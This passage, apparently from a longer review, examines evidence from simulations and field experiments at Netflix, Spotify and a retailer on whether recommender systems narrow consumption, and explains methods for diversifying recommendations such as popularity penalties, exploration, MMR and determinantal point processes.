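In October 2025, a few months earlier, the team had reported a simpler result in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). They ran a similar simulation on Amazon data alone and mostly compared end-of-run results at different adoption rates. Going from no adoption to full adoption reduced the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, while total demand usually became more concentrated. They concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy and narrows what the whole population buys, which is the diversity paradox again.

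The 2026 study also tracked individual diversity at each adoption rate over 24 months, and found that it fell with every algorithm on both datasets. A made-up example shows how this fits with the earlier result. Its numbers are average individual Gini coefficients, so higher values mean less variety.

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 0.40 | 0.50 |

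Comparing the two numbers in the last column suggests that recommendations made people's choices more varied, but comparing the numbers within either row shows that choices became less varied over time. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the paradox comes largely from making only the first comparison, and they call the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory".

That seems too strong. The first row shows what would have happened without recommendations, so comparing the rows is the right way to estimate their effect. In the simulation, people who followed recommendations still had more even habits after two years than people who did not. Their habits narrowed over time despite this advantage, but that trend can't show that recommendations cause the narrowing, because individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero.

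Part of the fall may also come from how the researchers measured it. Their individual Gini covers only items a person has already chosen. Someone who has played two artists ten times each has a Gini of 0. If they try a third artist once, the Gini rises to 0.29, although their range of artists has grown. The definitions suggest that each history accumulates over the simulation, so the measure could rise just because people keep sampling things they don't return to.

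The overlap between users can grow for a similar reason. Two people who each choose a random tenth of a large catalogue would have a Jaccard index of about 5%, which would rise to about 11% once each had chosen a fifth. On Amazon, overlap rose over time at every adoption rate, and this effect may explain some of that rise. It explains less well why overlap was so much greater at full adoption, since the simulated people made the same number of choices at every rate.

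### The analysts' settings

In the 2026 study's simulation, people who ignored the recommender always chose from a preset mix of items: 40% were globally popular, 40% were ones they already chose often, and 20% were random ones they had never tried. This mix makes people likely to narrow their habits even without a recommender.

The formula for choosing among those items pushes in the same direction. Apart from random noise and a bonus for rare items, an item's appeal is

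G × log(1 + popularity)

where G is the person's own Gini. (The formula also includes the person's average number of interactions, but this is the same for every item and so cancels out.) Nothing in it represents how much this person likes this item, so personal taste enters only through the old favourites. And the more uneven someone's habits become, the more popularity attracts them. Suppose one item has 1,000 purchases and another has 10. Without the noise and the bonus, and with the randomness of choices set to 1, a person whose G is 0.4 is about 6 times as likely to choose the popular item. At a G of 0.6, it is about 15 times. The simulated people therefore have a feedback loop of their own.

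These assumptions can't fully explain the results, because individual diversity also fell at full adoption, when nobody uses the separate set of items. They matter more for the claim that recommendations broaden people's habits. If the set had contained 60% unknown items, people choosing for themselves might have been more adventurous than people who followed the recommender, reversing the result. Barlacchi and colleagues kept the proportions fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

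Other simulations show that assumptions about behaviour can reverse a result. When Fleder and Hosanagar made their shoppers strongly averse to repeat purchases, the recommender that discounted popular products reduced the concentration of sales instead of increasing it. The shoppers ignored suggestions of hits they had already bought and accepted the less familiar ones. Chaney and colleagues assumed that people are less likely to choose items further down a list, so the tenth item must appeal to a user about six times as much as the first to be chosen over it. This assumption mattered less, since they got the same results with other rules.

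They also assumed that people's tastes never change. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) instead assumed that people respond better to items that match their tastes, and that each response moves their tastes further in the same direction. Tang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, less varied recommendations and more similar users are then "inevitable". For example, for users to become more alike, they must already lean strongly enough towards the same category.

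In the simplified equation behind the proof, a person's interest in a category grows each round at a rate that depends on how many items the category contains. Suppose interest in pop grows by 10% a round and interest in jazz by 5%, because the catalogue has twice as much pop. Someone who starts out twice as interested in jazz will prefer pop after 15 rounds. The model doesn't allow for boredom. The equation for user similarity also leaves out the setting that controls how personalised the recommendations are, so the same conclusion would follow if the system recommended items at random. The outcome that the proof shows to be inevitable therefore comes more from the model's assumptions about psychology than from any recommender.

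Analysts who agree on the large assumptions can still get different results. Barlacchi and colleagues used Amazon data and the same 40–40–20 split in two studies. In 2025, they found that SpectralCF made users moderately more alike, but in 2026 they found it was among the recommenders that homogenised users most. Between the studies, they changed which users they kept and how many months of data they trained the recommenders on, among other things, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

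Small choices can also go unreported. Lucherini and colleagues could not tell from Chaney and colleagues' description whether a new item stayed in a user's list after first appearing. They found such details critical to reproducing the results, and met often to discuss what single phrases meant. They also surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommender systems and social networks. In 12 of them, the researchers had built their own software, and there was very little consistency in what they measured. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that such varied methods and poor documentation make the results hard to interpret, repeat or generalise, and that simulations should meet the standards of laboratory experiments.

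Better documentation would not make the simulated people realistic. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera note in *From Monolith to Mosaic* that researchers commonly use one model of choice for all users, although keen and casual listeners may respond to the same list quite differently. Hazrati and Ricci found in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems* that nobody had shown any of the proposed models to produce choices close to people's real ones. Researchers could check the simulated choices against the Amazon and Last.fm data, which record what the same people bought or played on the days that the 2026 study simulated. The check would be imperfect because Amazon's own recommendations had already influenced some of those purchases.

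## Do recommenders on working services narrow what people consume?

Researchers who can change the recommender on a real service can record what its users choose instead of inventing their behaviour. Netflix ran such an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers between February and April 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better recommender spread viewing over more titles.

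For 60 days, one group of subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group had the version that most subscribers used, which engineers kept changing. Companies call this a holdback test because they hold new features back from some users to measure the features' combined effect.

| Outcome | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
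| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The HHI is the sum of squared shares. It would fall by the same amounts if a service that had spread its recommendations and plays evenly over 100 titles instead spread its recommendations over about 106 and its plays over about 101. The HHI for plays equals the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. With millions of subscribers, two random plays almost always come from different people, so the lower HHI means that subscribers' viewing overlapped slightly less.

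Aridor and colleagues sorted titles by how often people played them. The change reduced the share of recommendations and plays that went to the top 5%. Nearly all of the lost share went to the next 45%, and the bottom half barely gained.

The effect on the variety of what each person watched is less clear. People played more titles, but the study did not measure how different those titles were, and someone who mostly watches crime series adds little variety by starting another one.

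It is also unclear whether people liked the titles more. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the proportion of plays that lasted half an hour and the proportion of ratings that were positive both fell slightly. This may be because the better recommender persuaded people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped. When Aridor and colleagues tried to adjust for this, they could not tell whether the match between people and titles had improved or worsened.

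### How better predictions could spread viewing

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of a recommender that knows how popular each title is but has only rough evidence about each person's taste. In simplified notation, it calculates

score = average appeal + w × estimated personal taste

w = qd ÷ (1 + qd)

Here d is how much data the title has, and q is the quality of the technology. When either is close to zero, so is w, and the system falls back on popularity. A better system can learn more from the same data, so it gives personal taste more weight.

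In this made-up example, the estimates of one person's taste happen to be correct.

| Title | Average appeal | Personal taste | Data (d) | Score when q = 1 | Score when q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Moderately popular | 2.5 | +4 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Obscure | 1 | +6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The older system recommends the hit, and the better one recommends the moderately popular title. This person would enjoy the obscure title most, since its appeal and the person's taste add up to 7. But there is so little data on it that the system would recommend it only if q exceeded about 100.

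The model fits the results, but this does not prove that its explanation is correct. Its main predictions depend on the assumption that better technology helps moderately popular titles more than obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a mature service, where the system already matches hits to the right people and obscure titles have too little data. The experiment did not vary the amount of data about a title, so it could not test this explanation separately.

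The engineers also changed the model's structure and training during the 60 days, added specialised rankers for parts of the interface, and updated the model's inputs, embeddings and labels. They also changed the weight given in training to different actions, such as plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. This last change is closer to a value judgement than the others, because it alters what counts as a good recommendation. Part of the spread in viewing could have come from this change in aim rather than from better inference. The engineers had tested each change separately before releasing it, but Aridor and colleagues report only the combined effect on concentration.

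The engineers did not intend any of the changes to favour more or less popular titles. They mainly wanted more engagement, and the wider spread was a side effect. On the account that a system embodies only the values its designers intended, this one realised a wider spread without embodying it. A later change that raised engagement but concentrated viewing could pass the same kind of test.

The result comes from one subscription service, and all the researchers worked at Netflix, which benefits from evidence that its recommender helps both viewers and filmmakers. The two groups also had the same catalogue, so if a better recommender eventually leads studios to make more or fewer medium-sized series, the change will affect both groups and comparing the groups won't reveal it.

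### What if Netflix went back to an older method?

Sixty days of changes can only slightly affect a recommender that engineers have been improving for two decades. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of much larger changes by simulating what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one.

The researchers used 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American subscribers in early 2025. In their model, a person chooses one title a day, or nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the person's taste, and titles that Netflix recommends get a bonus that varies with their place on the page. The effects of taste and recommendation are hard to separate because Netflix recommends titles that people would probably like anyway. The researchers therefore relied on variation in what Netflix showed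 similar people, which came partly from random choices the system makes to learn.

The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less, with about a million users in each group. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. They then replaced the recommendations in the model and recalculated people's choices.

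| Replacement for the current recommender | Chance of watching anything | HHI of viewing | Gini of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles, for everybody | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The current recommender produced much less concentrated viewing than either the popularity list or matrix factorisation, the simple dot-product method. Concentration was close to the level under random recommendations, but the current recommender got many more people to watch something. The small difference in concentration suggests that most of it has causes other than the recommender. Even people with useless recommendations tend to find the hits through search or friends.

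The 37.5% figure depends on which version of matrix factorisation Zielnicki and colleagues used. They chose a basic one without tuning its settings, and they say it does not represent any particular system Netflix once used. Settings such as the embedding dimension can greatly affect how much of a catalogue this method recommends, so a carefully tuned version might have concentrated viewing less.

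In the simulation, people also trust a worse recommender as much as the current one, but in practice they would probably start to ignore it. The researchers therefore think they have underestimated the loss of engagement. By the same reasoning, they may have overestimated the increase in concentration, since a list of hits has less influence if people ignore it.

Five people worked on both Netflix studies, so the two are not independent. But the studies used different methods, and both found that moderately popular titles gain the most from good targeting. Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that hits appeal to almost everyone and need little targeting, while the least popular titles may be too niche to target well.

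### Podcasts on Spotify

In an earlier experiment, personalised recommendations also spread consumption across the catalogue, but they narrowed what individual listeners chose. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. One group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their own age group, gender and country. For the other group, a neural network chose podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic information.

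The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts. Its listening was also less concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.642 across the top 1,000 podcasts, against 0.692 for the other group. Listeners became more different from each other, with the distance between each person's mix of categories and the group's average rising by about 6%.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of the podcast categories each person played. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. The overall pattern was the opposite of the one in the six-film example.

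When everyone in the experiment is counted, average entropy was 21% higher in the personalised group. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, and personalisation increased the number of people who played one by 36%. The researchers preferred the average for listeners alone, because the average for everyone mostly reflects whether people listened at all. But personalisation changed who became a listener, so comparing the two groups of listeners could also mislead. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found that personalisation lowered their entropy too.

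Some of the fall in entropy could have come from the neural network recommending podcasts with fewer category tags. Spotify had 13 categories, and the researchers divided each play equally among a podcast's tags. Someone who played only *World's Best Parents*, which had four tags, would have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). Someone who played one comedy podcast and one true crime podcast, each with a single tag, would have an entropy of only 0.69. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall this explained, although they think a podcast with fewer tags probably covers a narrower range of subjects.

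Most of the differences shrank quickly after the two weeks. Spotify briefly removed the row and later gave everyone the personalised version. Because the groups no longer received different recommendations, the experiment can't show what months of personalised recommendations would do.

### Shopping with and without recommendations

Personalisation had the opposite effect on total demand in an older retail experiment. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017, final version 2019), Lee and Hosanagar analysed two weeks of data from a large retailer's Canadian website in August 2013, covering about 1.1 million users and 82,000 products.

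Most users saw no recommendations. A second group saw products that people with similar viewing histories had looked at, and a third saw products that people with similar purchases had bought. Both recommenders used collaborative filtering, and the retailer retrained them every three days.

Both recommenders made views and purchases more concentrated, and the one trained on purchases did so more. An engineer who chose to train on purchases, perhaps because they seem a more reliable sign of what people want, would also have chosen the recommender that narrowed consumption more.

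Sales of less popular products rose, but sales of popular products rose more. For example, if a popular kettle's sales rise from 100 to 130 and an obscure kettle's from 10 to 11, the obscure kettle earns its maker more, but its share of sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%. Makers of niche products would have been wrong to ask for the recommender's removal for reducing their sales. They would have had a better case for a recommender that divided the extra demand differently.

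Individual shoppers' purchases became slightly more varied on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Lee and Hosanagar also examined which products people bought together, and found that recommendations helped people explore new kinds of product, but that similar people explored the same ones. However, only about 1.5% of users bought anything, and most of those bought a single item, so these two weeks of records are weak evidence of how varied a person's shopping is.

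### Listening to music and reading news

Most of the evidence about music is observational. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used records of about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. They represented each song as an embedding, learned from which songs people put in the same playlists. They measured how similar each person's songs were, on average, to the centre of that person's listening.

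The vast majority of users chose more varied songs for themselves than the service chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to start choosing more of their music themselves. This could mean that recommendations narrow people's taste, but people might also use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something new. Anderson and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

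They also counted playlists made by editors as "programmed" listening, along with personalised playlists and automatic radio stations. This matters because *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push the diversity of listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. It also compared users' listening with popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. A listener who moved from radio to streaming could therefore hear less repetition but more music by popular artists.

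Research on news has a similar gap between what a system offers and what people choose. *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) took 1,000 articles from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, worked out which three further articles different recommenders would have suggested beside each one, and compared these suggestions with the choices of the newspaper's editors.

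The recommenders' suggestions were about as varied as the editors'. For instance, the average distance in topic between the original article and a suggested one was 91 for the editors and 90 for a collaborative filter that considered only the current article. The average was 116 for a collaborative filter that used readers' whole histories, about the same as for random selection. But individual suggestions varied a lot around these averages.

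These distances compare each suggestion with the article on the page, not with the other suggestions. Three reports on the same football match would therefore count as varied beside an article about pensions. Möller and colleagues did not examine differences in political viewpoint, and because they simulated the suggestions, they could not show what anyone would have read. They warned that rare subjects could gradually disappear if a system kept learning from readers' choices.

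According to Holtz and colleagues, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) found in a field experiment that personalising part of a news website made individuals' reading less varied, even in sections the site had not personalised. A recommender could therefore narrow what people read while offering as wide a range of articles as an editor, if it made articles on their favourite subjects easier to find.

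### Why do the studies disagree?

The researchers compared recommenders with very different alternatives.

| Study | Alternative | Spread across the catalogue | Variety for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Netflix's recommender without the latest changes | Wider | More titles, of unknown variety |
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular with similar age groups, genders and countries | Wider | Narrower among listeners |
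| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Narrower | No clear change |
| Anderson and colleagues | Music people chose themselves | Not compared | Narrower, but the cause is unclear |
| Möller and colleagues | Editors' suggestions | Not compared | Similar or wider, in suggestions only |

A single recommender can concentrate consumption compared with one alternative and spread it compared with another. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated market, both recommenders concentrated consumption compared with no recommendations and spread it compared with a best-seller list. Lee and Hosanagar made the first kind of comparison in the retail experiment and reported narrowing, while Holtz and colleagues made the second kind for podcasts and reported the reverse. In Netflix's simulated results, the current recommender likewise concentrated viewing slightly more than random suggestions and much less than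 a popularity list.

Both comparisons are useful, because some shops are deciding whether to add a recommender and some engineers are deciding whether to replace the one they already run.

Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement between studies, but probably not the main disagreement. Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retail study's partly because they counted podcast categories, while earlier researchers counted sales. But their Gini coefficient for individual podcasts also showed a wider spread. Lee and Hosanagar found more concentration whether they counted individual products or product types. The choice of measure matters more in the Netflix simulation, where switching to a popularity list caused a large shift towards the biggest hits. This shift raised the HHI by 42.5% but left the Gini almost unchanged.

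The experiments were also too short to test whether some kinds of narrowing build up over months or years as systems retrain, as simulations have suggested. A longer holdback test would still only measure differences between the two recommenders. Viewing could become more concentrated in both groups while the improved version still looked better, much as individual diversity fell at every adoption rate in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues.

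Finally, the recommenders differed in ability and data. The retailer used a standard collaborative filter with default settings and 60 days of earlier records, and most of its users visited only once during the experiment. Netflix's engineers had developed its system over many years, and its subscribers often had long viewing histories. In the model by Aridor and colleagues, improvements to a weak system mostly help it match people with hits. Moderately popular titles gain most from later improvements, and obscure ones only when the technology is extremely good. This would explain why an early recommender could concentrate demand while improvements to a mature one spread it out.

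The Spotify experiment complicates that explanation, because the neural network spread listening across more podcasts even though nobody in the experiment had ever played one on the service. The network had data on what music they liked, which may have made up for the missing podcast history. It also had an easier comparison than the retailer's recommender, since the other group saw only podcasts that were already popular.

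## Which methods make recommendations more varied, and what do they cost?

Netflix's engineers spread viewing over more titles while trying to raise engagement, but engineers who try to make recommendations more varied do not always change what people consume. In *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with a large music-streaming service that also recommends videos. Some users got recommendations from the usual algorithm, and others from a version modified to give more diverse ones. On average, the modified version did not make people's viewing more diverse, and it slightly reduced the number of days on which they clicked on anything.

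But active users, who account for most of the viewing, watched as much as before when their recommendations became more diverse. For every 1% increase in the diversity of their recommendations, the diversity of what they watched rose by 0.55%. This may be because a service has enough data on its active users to find unfamiliar videos they will like, while its varied recommendations to occasional users are closer to guesses.

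Engineers can make recommendations more varied at several stages, from training the model to arranging the final list. The stage they choose affects which kind of variety increases and what they give up in return.

### Penalising popularity

Recommender models are trained to predict accurately, and favouring hits is often an easy way to do that. In *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation*, Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2020) tested a matrix factorisation model on pairs of films, one that a user had rated and one that the user had not. The model scored the rated film higher 98% of the time when that film was a hit and the other was only moderately popular, but 53% of the time when the rated film was moderately popular and the other was a hit, close to the 50% expected by chance.

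To counter this, they added a penalty to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × |correlation between prediction error and popularity|

If a model predicts users' choices of hits much better than their choices of other items, the correlation is strong and the loss goes up. Suppose model 1 has a prediction error of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.50, and model 2 has an error of 0.34 and a correlation of 0.10. With λ at 0.2, the value Boratto and colleagues used, the loss is 0.34 for model 1 and 0.29 for model 2, so training favours model 2. With λ at 0.05, the loss is 0.31 for model 1 and 0.33 for model 2, so training favours model 1.

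The penalty had little effect by itself. Boratto and colleagues also changed the sampling so that training compared each chosen item with less popular items half the time and with more popular items the other half. The new sampling spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, increasing aggregate diversity. Adding the penalty then gave less popular items a more equal chance of reaching the people who liked them.

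These tests used old records of film ratings and online courses. Accuracy fell on the ordinary test data, but the loss almost disappeared when every item had the same number of test ratings. Boratto and colleagues prefer the balanced test because ordinary records over-represent popular items. But a company that judges its system by total clicks would still notice the loss, since popular items attract many of those clicks. One of the course models already had little popularity bias, and the treatment only made it less accurate.

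Methods that reduce popularity bias may produce recommendations that users don't like, even if accuracy doesn't fall. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues point out in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* that researchers know little about how listeners perceive the music these methods suggest. Enlarging the embedding dimension can also reduce popularity bias, but it requires more memory and computing.

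Another correction adjusts the scores from an existing ranking model, so it doesn't require a new one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, tried it on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. The model's average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 across video categories, so videos from the best-liked categories tended to fill the top places. The researchers divided each video's score by the average rate at which people watched videos in its category for at least 18 seconds or to the end.

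For example, a user might have a 50% chance of watching a film clip for that long and a 30% chance of watching a woodworking video. If the category averages are 45% and 19%, the adjusted scores are 1.11 and 1.58, so the woodworking video ranks first. This correction favours a person's distinctive tastes over what they are most likely to watch next, as did the sampling method that put a jazz record above a hit in Cheng's analysis.

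### Showing uncertain items in order to learn

A system that shows only items it predicts people will like collects little data on how they would respond to anything else. Li and colleagues found that, over a month, many users saw almost no new categories of video after the first week. Exploration means showing some items whose appeal is uncertain, partly to find out whether people like them.

Li and colleagues used a method called Thompson sampling to choose categories to explore. For each category, the system draws a random guess of how often people respond well:

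guess ~ Beta(S + α, F + β)

S is the number of good responses so far, such as comments, and F is the number of bad ones, such as leaving within three seconds. Beta is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Engineers choose α and β, which set its shape before there are any responses, and it narrows as responses accumulate. The system recommends videos from the categories with the highest guesses.

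Suppose cooking has 600 good responses and 400 bad ones, and astronomy has three of each. With α and β at 0, as in the experiment, the guesses for cooking stay close to 0.6. The guesses for astronomy are centred on 0.5 but vary widely, so astronomy gets the higher guess about 32% of the time. If astronomy later reaches 300 good responses and 300 bad ones, it will almost never get the higher guess. The system explores a category while there is little evidence about it, and mostly stops once there is enough evidence that people prefer something else.

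The researchers also tried a simpler rule in the ranking stage. A quarter of the time, the system reduced the weight of one category that the user had recently watched a lot or that dominated the top of the list. And 15% of the time, it raised the weight of a category that the user seemed likely to watch next but that was not already a recent favourite or at the top of the list. The researchers thought it too risky to promote new categories without considering the user's interests.

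Exploration reduces the number of successful recommendations at first if people dislike the new items being tried. Suppose 30 out of 100 recommendations normally succeed. If the system gives five of the 100 places to items with a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes falls to 29. The benefit comes later, if some of the new items turn out to be popular or reveal an interest that the system had missed.

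The system may also learn something that serves a different aim from its designers', as probably happened when the digital well-being campaign ended up raising engagement.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Penalties and exploration change which items score well, but the top ten can still be nearly identical. A re-ranking method called maximal marginal relevance (MMR) addresses this directly. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein, who used it to reorder documents and produce summaries.

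MMR builds the list one item at a time. It starts with the most relevant item, and then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the items already chosen

When the list has several items, engineers usually count only the similarity to the closest one. Suppose item A is already in first place, and B and C are candidates for second.

| | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score when λ = 0.7 | Score when λ = 0.9 |
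|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.675 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 | 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.53 |

C scores higher than B when λ is 0.7 but lower when it is 0.9, and the order changes at about 0.76. The data don't determine which side of that number to choose, so λ is another setting that two engineers can disagree on even if they accept all the same predictions. They also have to choose a measure of similarity. Studies of films and recipes found that a measure that suits one kind of item may not match what people notice in another.

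MMR increases individual diversity, but it doesn't compare one user's list with another's. So if C is the same popular item for everybody, MMR will make people's lists more alike, as the engineer's rule did in the six-film example.

Amazon's Prime Video has used a version of MMR to arrange the rows on its page, so that neighbouring rows don't contain the same type of content or offer. According to *Customer Long Term Propensity Driven Prime Video Page Composition*, the best version in an A/B test raised engagement by 4.6%. This version also accounted for customers' long-term interests and gave a bonus to types of content the system had little data on, so it is hard to tell how much MMR contributed.

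### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares each candidate only with the most similar item already in the list, so it can miss redundancy that comes from several items together. Suppose the list has a comedy and a documentary whose similarity is 0. One candidate, a comic documentary, has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them. Another, a comedy thriller, has a similarity of 0.7 to the comedy and 0 to the documentary. If the candidates are equally relevant, MMR gives them the same score because each has a similarity of 0.7 to its closest match, even though the thriller adds a genre and the comic documentary adds almost nothing new.

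A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability model that judges the whole set. If each item is an arrow of length 1, as in the earlier drawing of embeddings, the determinant of the table of similarities is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Arrows that point in similar directions span little volume. For the three films, the determinants are

- with the comic documentary: 1 − 0.7² − 0.7² = 0.02
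- with the comedy thriller: 1 − 0.7² = 0.51

To include relevance, a common version multiplies the determinant by the square of each item's relevance. For the items in the MMR example, the relevance of A is the same in both pairs, so only the rest matters:

- B: 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.14
- C: 0.60² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.36

C wins. The formula has no λ, but engineers can still change the balance between relevance and variety. For example, if they raised relevance to the fifth power instead of squaring it, B would win by 0.084 to 0.077.

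YouTube tested a DPP on its home page. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018) describe training the model on examples of users' preferences instead of writing rules for variety by hand. They report substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement. They also warn that such a model can easily make recommendations seem worse if its definition of diversity doesn't match what users perceive. The test measured success by engagement, so it shows that this variety was good for YouTube's business, and probably for its users' enjoyment, but not that people's viewing spread over more of the catalogue.

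Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a cultural aim in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*. They used it at pass Culture, a French public scheme that helps young people pay for cultural activities and aims to broaden the range they take part in.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Finding the best possible set is impractical when there are many candidates, so engineers usually add one item at a time, as in MMR. Li and colleagues considered even this too slow for their platform. They instead measured variety within a sliding window of ten consecutive videos, because people swipe through videos one after another and notice repetition among neighbours. By their estimate, the computation for a DPP grows with the square of the number of candidates, while theirs grows with the number of candidates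 times the length of the list. Their method would therefore need about a thirtieth of the computation to choose ten videos from 300 candidates.

Another approach gives each additional item of the same kind less credit. For instance, a team could add up the scores in each category, take the square root of each total and add the roots. Two comedies with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would together be worth √1.7, or about 1.30. The better comedy and a documentary with a score of 0.5 would be worth √0.9 + √0.5, or about 1.66, so the documentary would take second place. *Adaptive, Personalized Diversity for Visual Discovery* (2018) describes a live test of such a method, which ran for at least a week with at least 100,000 users in each group. People viewed fewer items in the same amount of time than with a simpler method that treated categories and scores separately. They may have found each item more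 interesting or just browsed more slowly.

### Caps and calibration

The simplest re-ranking rule is a cap, such as a limit of two articles per source. Suppose a news app has room for four articles. The four most likely to be clicked all come from one newspaper, with click probabilities of 8%, 7%, 6% and 5%, and the next two come from two other newspapers, at 4% and 3%. Without a cap, the app shows the first four, and the expected number of clicks is 0.26. With a limit of two per source, it falls to 0.22, a loss of about 15%. The true loss could be smaller, because a reader who has seen two articles from one newspaper may be less interested in a third.

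A cap is easy to explain and check, but it guarantees variety only in what it counts, so all three newspapers could be covering the same football match. It also sets the same limit for a reader who loves variety and one who opens the app for a single newspaper. *CAViaR* (2023) criticises hand-written rules for ignoring such preferences and for balancing variety and relevance badly. Its method predicts how much a lack of variety will reduce a user's engagement with each item, and adjusts the item's score accordingly. In an A/B test on Facebook's video service, this raised engagement by 1.7% and daily users by 1.5%. But a rule that learns from engagement will add variety only where people respond to it, so it cannot replace a cap meant to limit one publisher's influence.

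Calibration can serve as a re-ranking method as well as a measure. The system looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − w) × average relevance − w × calibration score

where w is a setting and the calibration score is 0 when the list has the same mix of categories as the user's past choices. Suppose someone's history is 70% comedies and 30% documentaries. A list of nine comedies and one documentary has an average relevance of 0.60 and a calibration score of 0.22. A list of seven comedies and three documentaries has an average relevance of 0.56 and a calibration score of 0. If w is 0.5, the more balanced list wins by 0.28 to 0.19. If w is 0.1, the list dominated by comedies wins by 0.52 to 0.50.

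Calibration keeps a person's minor interests in their recommendations, where ranking by relevance tends to leave them out, but it does not introduce new interests. It can even reduce individual diversity if the uncalibrated list was more varied than the person's history.

A platform can also aim for a chosen mix of content instead of matching each user's history. In a field experiment in six countries, Pinterest changed its suggestions to show a more balanced range of skin tones. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports that engagement with previously under-represented content rose by 15%, while overall activity on the platform did not change. People's consumption also became more balanced across groups. Matching suggestions to each user's history would have preserved any imbalance in that history.

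### Which stage works best?

Most trials test one method on one service, so it is hard to compare the methods' drawbacks. Li and colleagues tested three methods on the same platform, each at two stages. The experiments lasted 3 to 13 days and involved over ten million users. The table shows changes relative to users with the normal system. "Repetition" is how often videos in a short run come from the same broad category, and "range" is the number of narrower categories a user was shown during the test.

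| Method and stage | Repetition | Range | Likes | Comments | Average time in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, candidate generation | −1.1% | +1.3% | −0.2% | 0.0% | −0.03% |
| Exploration, main ranking | −1.6% | +0.8% | 0.0% | +0.2% | −0.02% |
| Dividing by category average, rough first ranking | −0.9% | +2.8% | −1.1% | −1.3% | +0.10% |
| Dividing by category average, main ranking | −3.3% | +3.4% | +0.4% | −0.4% | +0.14% |
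| Sliding window, main ranking | −4.6% | −0.2% | +0.7% | −0.8% | +0.02% |
| Sliding window, re-ranking | −2.3% | −0.1% | +0.4% | −0.3% | +0.08% |

The sliding window reduced repetition the most but did not widen the range of categories. Someone who used to see ten cooking videos followed by ten football videos might now see the two alternate, which feels more varied even though the subjects are the same. Dividing by the category average both reduced repetition and widened the range. Whether a team chose the sliding window would therefore depend on whether it measured repetition or range.

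Li and colleagues conclude that the main ranking stage is the best place to increase variety. Earlier in the process, too many candidates are videos the user would not like. By the time of re-ranking, only a few dozen videos are left, and most of them match the user's main interests.

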